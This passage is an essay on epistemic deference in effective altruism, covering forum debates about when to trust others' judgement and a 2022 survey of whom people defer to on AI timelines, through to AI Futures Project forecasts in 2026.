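Aird agreed with the second and third arguments but only partly with the first, because people are much less interchangeable than donations. Suppose Alice's impression is that X matters most, Bob's is that Y does, and each trusts the other's judgement a fair bit. If Alice is far better suited to Y, both may think it best for her to work on Y and Bob to work on X. Suppose, for illustration, that each would achieve three units of work on the problem that suits them and one on the other. Following their own impressions would produce one unit of work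 on each problem, while swapping would produce three on each.

Aird also thought it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression on every topic relevant to a career, so some people should specialise in working out what the community ought to believe about particular questions. Acting on all-things-considered beliefs needn't send everyone to the same problem, because people can keep track of their uncertainty and spread their efforts across a portfolio. xccf replied that a portfolio requires knowing where people and money are already going, as well as how uncertain everyone is. A job offer can help, because it suggests that someone who can see the whole allocation thinks an area needs more people.

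Part of the disagreement comes from treating "Which problem matters most?" and "What should I work on?" as the same question. Alice's all-things-considered belief about what to work on should take into account that she understands X better, finds it more motivating, or expects few others to choose it. So xccf's second and third arguments are compatible with Aird's rule, and Aird accepted both. The first argument is stronger when people can't see what everyone else is working on, because they then can't choose work that balances the overall portfolio.

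In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen extended the second and third arguments. Someone who takes an opinion from another person doesn't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't properly use it to plan or update it correctly when new evidence comes in. For example, a donor might believe, purely on an expert's word, that bednets are the best way to prevent malaria. If she reads that mosquitoes in one region now survive the insecticide, she can't tell whether this is a minor problem or ruins the case for bednets, because she doesn't know how much that case depended on the insecticide. She may not even read such reports, since she is going to defer anyway.

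Benson-Tilsen adds that people often infer beliefs from what others do. If a leader acts for the sake of appearances, followers may sincerely adopt a belief the leader never had. Benson-Tilsen still thinks it often makes sense to defer, but advises people to give what they can see for themselves substantial weight in their decisions. One reader replied that delegating beliefs brings massive gains in efficiency, and probably in accuracy too, provided people delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Another suggested that researchers defer about what is worth investigating. If someone they trust is confident of a surprising claim, they can plan to look into it without adopting it.

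### Decision-makers, experts and explorers

Lewis worries that modesty could be parasitic, since modest people can rely on evidence that others gather without gathering any themselves. He answers by keeping the two credences separate. A researcher can build and argue for a model that contradicts the experts, accept that the experts are probably right, and still think the work worthwhile because someone on such a path may find something better. If 20 researchers each pursue a different unpopular idea with an independent 5 per cent chance of being right, each should expect to fail, but the group should still want them to try because the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

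Lewis isn't sure that people can work like this. Few may be able to spend a career on an idea they think is probably a dead end, and the best researchers may need to be overconfident. If so, he suggests that a community could have both eccentric people who look for new ideas and well-calibrated people who evaluate them.

Emrik, who doubts that most people can keep the two beliefs apart for long, worked out such a division with three roles in another comment on Joey's post.

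Decision-makers allocate money, work or power. Their impact depends on having accurate beliefs, so they should defer whenever someone seems to have better information. Deferring this often makes them risky to defer to, because others can't easily tell whose evidence they are passing on.

Experts, including forecasters, try to form accurate beliefs that others can safely defer to. This can mean reporting independent impressions, or sharing likelihood ratios, like the 3:1 in the odds example, so that others can add the evidence to their own.

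Explorers look for insights that the community lacks. If a problem is still open, the usual approaches may not be enough, so explorers should think somewhat differently from everyone else and search in different places from each other. It matters little whether they are right about things that others already have right.

Nobody fits one role all the time. A researcher might be an explorer at work and a decision-maker when choosing where to donate. The scheme explains why "defer more" and "defer less" can both be good advice, but it doesn't determine how many explorers a community needs or who should be one.

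Joey thinks that the right amount of deference depends mainly on how much someone knows and how much time they will put in. John, who has read one book about EA and has a settled career, gives 10 per cent of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends, and Joey approves. Sally has worked in EA for years, knows of promising projects that most people have missed, and has spent dozens of hours investigating some of them. She still divides her donations evenly among the EA funds because the grantmakers have more experience. Joey regards this as a real loss, since Sally could have been a good grantmaker and her choice depends more on values. Even John has less reason to defer to GiveWell on how to weigh extra income against lives saved than on how to fight malaria.

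In the comments, Stefan Schubert argued that many effective altruists defer too little, because people in general put far too much weight on their own beliefs and EA members have probably not fully corrected for this. Asked for examples, Schubert pointed to work on causes that seemed much less effective than the consensus choices, but acknowledged that anyone who disagreed about the causes would also disagree about the deference. Joey replied that experienced people had advised against founding several organisations that turned out to be very valuable. One of the two Joey named was FTX, which collapsed five months later. It is hard to show from cases like these that people defer too much or too little, because both sides judge the deference by how they think things turned out.

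### Deferring openly

Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Tools for deferring gracefully*, which starts from the premise that everyone defers on most questions. The first step is to notice when one is deferring. A person may be deferring if an idea comes to mind with someone's name attached, if they can't recall the arguments for it, or if they feel nervous about saying the opposite. They can then say that they might be deferring, without inventing reasons. Benson-Tilsen considers this respectable, because investigating an important question takes a lot of work, and thinks deferring is shameful only when a person pretends not to be doing it.

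Several of the tools make it easier for others to challenge a borrowed view. Someone who trusts Carol about a topic can tell a critic to debate Carol and promise to reconsider if she loses. They can also say what would make them stop trusting her. Benson-Tilsen, for example, has no independent guess about whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Benson-Tilsen would be hard to persuade with arguments about virology, but could lose confidence in an expert who had made visible errors or had fake credentials. The person deferring stays responsible for the belief and can withdraw their trust at any time.

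Speakers can also separate what they add from what they have picked up elsewhere. Instead of "I think Novavax is better than Moderna", a person could say that an internet search favoured Novavax, and that they took both vaccines and had fewer side effects from Novavax. The listener then knows that the speaker's own contribution is one person's experience. Speakers should name their sources and give the probability they had before adjusting for other people's views. Sometimes they can argue from a weaker claim that they can defend themselves. For example, someone defending IVF can rely on their own confidence about seven-day-old embryos and leave aside what experts think about two-month-old ones.

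Nobody appears to have tested whether these habits improve anyone's beliefs, and Benson-Tilsen admits to using them only "a bit". The habits also leave open how to choose whom to trust. In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai objected that people planning a career around a question could have become experts on it first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of the questions at issue would take at least a career to master, and that newcomers can't wait that long before starting work. Benson-Tilsen had mentored many such newcomers, who asked established researchers at workshops what to work on, but never found a way to make them see that they were picking up a consensus to defer to.

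## Who defers to whom on AI timelines and AI risk

Newcomers who adopt a consensus about AI safety usually also adopt an AI timeline, which is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The estimate is often a median year or a probability distribution. Timelines affect which research projects look worth starting and whether a long degree makes sense, but most people don't have time to work one out from scratch.

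Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of those who report timelines had formed an independent impression. People might be mistaking each other's dates for independent impressions when all of the dates came from the same small group of, say, ten people. They would then be too confident in their dates, and the community might think the question was more or less settled because it kept hearing the same answers. Groups who mostly talk to each other could converge for no good reason, although Clarke saw some value in different groups working from different assumptions. People who don't discuss how they defer also don't have to check whether their method makes sense.

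Evan Gaensbauer described a similar case from 2018 in a comment on the post. More than a dozen people told Gaensbauer that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They believed this because many smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of them traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who turned out to be right about a year later. They did well to believe him, but anyone who counted their views as a dozen independent judgements would have been just as confident if he had been wrong.

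Clarke recommends saying whom you defer to and how, instead of just "median 2040", and asking other people how they got their dates. One of the post's model statements is "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to". In another, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into "bio anchors", a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with biology. They got a median of 2030 but don't know the report well enough to say whether they accept its assumptions. The listener learns that the numbers are the speaker's and the framework is Cotra's, which "my independent impression is 2030" would not have made clear.

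### The 2022 survey

Clarke's post linked to a survey that asked whom respondents deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered it. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported the results the following March.

Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. A middle group followed: Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano; Yudkowsky; and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone ranked lower. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the groups.

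Some of these people rely on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke also counted them by cluster. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report made up an Open Philanthropy cluster. Clarke grouped Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, and put Kokotajlo in a cluster of his own. The five people respondents named most, apart from themselves, fell into these three clusters, which fits Clarke's original suspicion fairly well. Clarke found more variety than expected among the less common names, but thought some of those people probably deferred to the leading clusters too.

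The survey was open to anyone who saw the post, so the respondents may not resemble Forum users in general, let alone the people whose decisions depend on timelines. It also didn't measure how much respondents had changed their estimates, so someone who had adopted Cotra's median outright and someone who had shifted a year towards it could give the same answer. A commenter on the original post suggested measuring this directly by asking people for a credence, showing them someone else's, and asking again.

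The number of people who named themselves is the hardest result to interpret. Respondents may have differed on how thoroughly they had to check a borrowed argument before counting it as their own view. Clarke also suspected that people with their own views were more eager to respond, because "it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter thought anonymity wouldn't fix this, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they lack a view, and suggested the title "Who do people claim to defer to?"

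One respondent commented on the LessWrong copy of the results that they had probably put "inside view" when they actually had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs absorbed from the people around them. Even where they seemed to have their own view, it was strongly influenced by knowing that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo five or seven years. If this was common, the survey overstates the number of independent impressions.

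### Arguments that carry the speaker's authority

That respondent had heard plenty of arguments as well as dates. Emrik, commenting on Clarke's first post, explained why arguments may not be enough to make a view independent. When someone gives technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons when they are using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted to doing this "loads".

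In reply to someone else, Clarke maintained, as Aird does, that being persuaded by an argument is not deference. Emrik's objection that people often can't tell whether they were persuaded or deferred doesn't refute this. A rough check is to imagine hearing the same argument from a stranger, or learning that the speaker has since abandoned the conclusion without saying why. If your confidence would fall sharply, much of it came from the speaker.

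Even a listener who passes that check may have heard a biased selection of arguments. Emrik asks whether the speaker would have mentioned the counterarguments, and how the listener came to be in that conversation. Suppose there are six equally strong arguments about whether AI will reach some milestone by 2035, three that each double the odds and three that each halve them. Someone who starts at 1:1 and hears all six ends at 1:1, but if they hear only the three in favour, they end at 8:1, a credence of 0.89. By Aird's definition that 0.89 is an independent impression, because they gave no weight to anyone's opinion. Nine friends who heard the same three arguments would share the error.

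Experts may also have chosen their field because of what they already believed. String theorists know the most about whether string theory is true, but few people would become string theorists if they thought it was false. Emrik cites a survey in which 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 per cent of all the philosophers surveyed. People who work on AI risk probably chose their field for a similar reason.

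We can't tell from these percentages how much to discount the experts, because studying a subject can also change people's minds, and we don't know what they believed before they started. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who now works with Kokotajlo, used to apply such a discount. In 2021 his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for them. By January 2024 it was 2038, after AI had improved faster than he expected. This suggests that the short timelines he was discounting were based partly on knowledge, even if selection also contributed.

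Emrik's last worry is that the two beliefs are hard to keep apart. Someone who thinks a friend's estimate is better than theirs, but doesn't understand the model behind it, may throw out their own model and adopt the friend's number. Emrik calls this deferring "destructively". The new number may be more accurate, but the person is no better placed to update it than the donor who took the case for bednets on trust. Holding an independent impression alongside the all-things-considered belief would preserve the person's own model, but in Emrik's experience the two "bleed into each other over time".

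Geoffrey Miller pointed out the opposite failure, which he called "anti-deference". The psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are arguably experts on relevant questions, but they disagree with the usual view in AI safety. If Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, people who don't take him seriously might respond by expecting AGI even sooner. If they were only ignoring him, their timelines wouldn't change. Expecting AGI sooner makes sense only if Marcus is more likely to say this when it is false than when it is true, and few people would defend that claim explicitly. Miller thought the community also neglected whole fields, such as mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology.

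The survey results are at least consistent with Miller's complaint. Respondents gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers. Clarke approved, because many of those researchers gave inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI isn't their job. Those are reasons to give the surveys less weight, but the results would look the same if respondents preferred members of their own group for worse reasons.

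### Trust in Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy

The same problems arise with AI risk, where people often defer to Yudkowsky. In April 2022 he published a post known as "Death with Dignity", in which he took it as almost certain that AI would soon kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) thought this view was wrong and would be very damaging if the community adopted it. He observed that the post contained no substantial arguments and would have had far less impact under another name. With so few arguments in the post, readers can hardly have used them to justify trusting him.

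In November 2025 Benson-Tilsen described the same habit from the speaker's side. When asked in 2016 why they were working on decision theory, Benson-Tilsen would give a chain of technical reasons that ran from possible agents to ways of setting an AI's values. Benson-Tilsen now wishes they had said that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and they knew some maths. The technical reasons were true and useful, but they weren't the main cause of the choice, so rebutting them would have changed nothing. One commenter suggested giving the actual cause of the belief and then the best argument for it.

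Benson-Tilsen had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, and Wei Dai disputed this. Dai had thought several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements were obvious mistakes at the time, and had argued against them in writing. Dai believed people had wrongly trusted Yudkowsky to choose a strategy because he was good at laying out the strategic background. Benson-Tilsen replied that people can defer too much even to the best person available, and that the case was meant to show such deference going badly. The argument grew heated enough that Benson-Tilsen banned Dai from commenting on their posts.

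Dai's distinction is useful regardless of who is right about Yudkowsky. Someone who defers to Yudkowsky on AI could be accepting his view that misaligned AI is dangerous, his probability of disaster, or his choice of research topics. A good record on one of these is limited evidence about the others.

The following month, Yudkowsky made his own complaint about deference in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He accused Open Philanthropy and EA, especially in Oxford, of having held bad views on timelines and the risk of disaster. He believed that these views had controlled funding and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main example was Cotra's 2020 bio anchors report.

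One reply was that Open Philanthropy published such reports to advance the discussion, and that a median timeline of about 30 years had made little difference to its grants for technical research. People nearly always want to act on timelines shorter than their median, because those scenarios are easier to influence. If so, an applicant who tried to infer the funder's beliefs from its grants would have got them wrong. But the reply covers only grants, and the report probably did affect what many readers believed, since the survey's respondents named Cotra more often than anyone except themselves.

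In a later comment, Cotra said that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and to engineers there and at the evaluator METR. She said they understood the conceptual arguments as well as she did and had far more hands-on experience with AI systems, which she didn't regularly use in her work. Anyone who decided in 2022 to defer to Cotra and hasn't reconsidered may now be relying on Greenblatt without knowing it.

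### Model outputs and all-things-considered forecasts

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead publish more detail about their timelines than almost anyone else. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is best known for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. In January 2026, the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* presented the outputs of its forecasting models alongside each author's "all-things-considered" forecasts. It also listed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, which the project now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

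| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes most of his changes to evidence or model results. The exception is his move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten why he made it, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Emrik's worry evidently applies to professional forecasters too.

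The project uses "all-things-considered" slightly differently from Aird. Its January post defines these forecasts as predictions of what will happen in the world, including adjustments to the models' outputs. Lifland's median for an "Automated Coder" (an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding) was about a year and a half later than his model's. His AGI median was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Someone could have these doubts about a model without access to other people's opinions. In the three-way division between model, private judgement and belief after hearing from peers, the adjustments mostly account for the difference between the first two.

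The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the reasons concerned measured progress in coding, but the authors also gave a little weight to the views of some researchers they respect at AI companies, who still expected automated AI research even sooner. They argued that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must be at least some evidence in favour.

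The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update included a simple forecast in which Kokotajlo set one input partly by deferring to others. The forecast takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2 and the factor for an Automated Coder at 20, so the result has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used 5 months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought that growth was slower.

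At 5 months per doubling, the milestone is about 21 months away. At 3.5 months, it would be about 15. So if Kokotajlo would otherwise have accepted the survey figure, deference delayed the model's forecast by about half a year. The three authors then adjusted the model's output to reach their all-things-considered forecasts, almost entirely for other reasons, such as shortages of training data and unknown flaws in the model. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60. The model's output is therefore not an independent impression, since most of the deference went into it rather than into the later adjustments.

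Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, say, a government slowing it down. Anyone who uses one of these dates in their own plans would need to add their own estimate of how likely a slowdown is.

Even carefully labelled forecasts can be misreported. The January post was a response to newspapers that had compared the year the authors once thought most likely with the new model's median, as though both were the same kind of forecast. Several had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the project's website that was based on Lifland's settings.

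Readers who do look closely can use the separate numbers to find out why two people disagree. After the April update, Lifland traced the gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave June 2028 for the Automated Coder. Changing the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Using Lifland's view of how long those tasks must become moved it to December 2029, almost exactly Lifland's own result. The remaining gap between their all-things-considered views was mostly what Lifland called a "pure vibes-level difference" about coding agents.

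If Lewis is right, two peers who have discussed the evidence this thoroughly should reach similar forecasts. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), noticed that the two forecasters hadn't, even though Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away. Lifland found this "somewhat concerning". Another reader preferred that forecasters keep their different views, with no pressure to conform, unless one began to do clearly better on questions with known answers. Publishing both forecasts seems better for outsiders, who can average the two numbers themselves but couldn't recover them from a joint forecast. The August update was still the AI Futures Project's most recent forecast in late November 2026.

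### Using other people's timelines

Some people may not need a precise date. *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most updates to forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong plan, and that people follow them partly because it feels like a game. Someone campaigning for a pause in AI development would do much the same whether the median forecast was 2029 or 2033, but the difference might affect someone deciding whether to begin a five-year doctorate.

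People who do need a date have to choose a source. One Forum user had considered, half jokingly, assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around whichever came up. The forecasters were all cleverer and better informed than the user, who saw no basis for choosing between them. The user later came to see rolling a die as a way of avoiding the subject. Choosing professional forecasters favours a good track record, while choosing the heads of AI companies favours inside information, so no way of deferring is neutral. The user still planned to defer, but only after learning enough to understand why the experts disagreed.

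In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued instead that the same disagreement should make everyone's forecast wider. To be confident of a narrow range of years, you would have to think your epistemic peers are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than you do, but they do about half the time. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years after 2026.

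Ord suggested that mixing several experts' distributions would be a reasonable start. This differs from averaging their medians. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure that it will arrive between 2044 and 2048. The average of their medians is 2038, a year both rule out. A mixture gives each period a 50 per cent chance, so a planner would prepare for either.

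A commenter who mostly agreed with Ord gave about a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. The commenter explained in a footnote that, to avoid deference cascades, they had given numbers somewhat closer to their view before deferring to anyone. After deferring, their distribution would be a bit wider and its median a bit later. They couldn't completely separate the two views, because even the one before deferring came from talking to a wide range of people.
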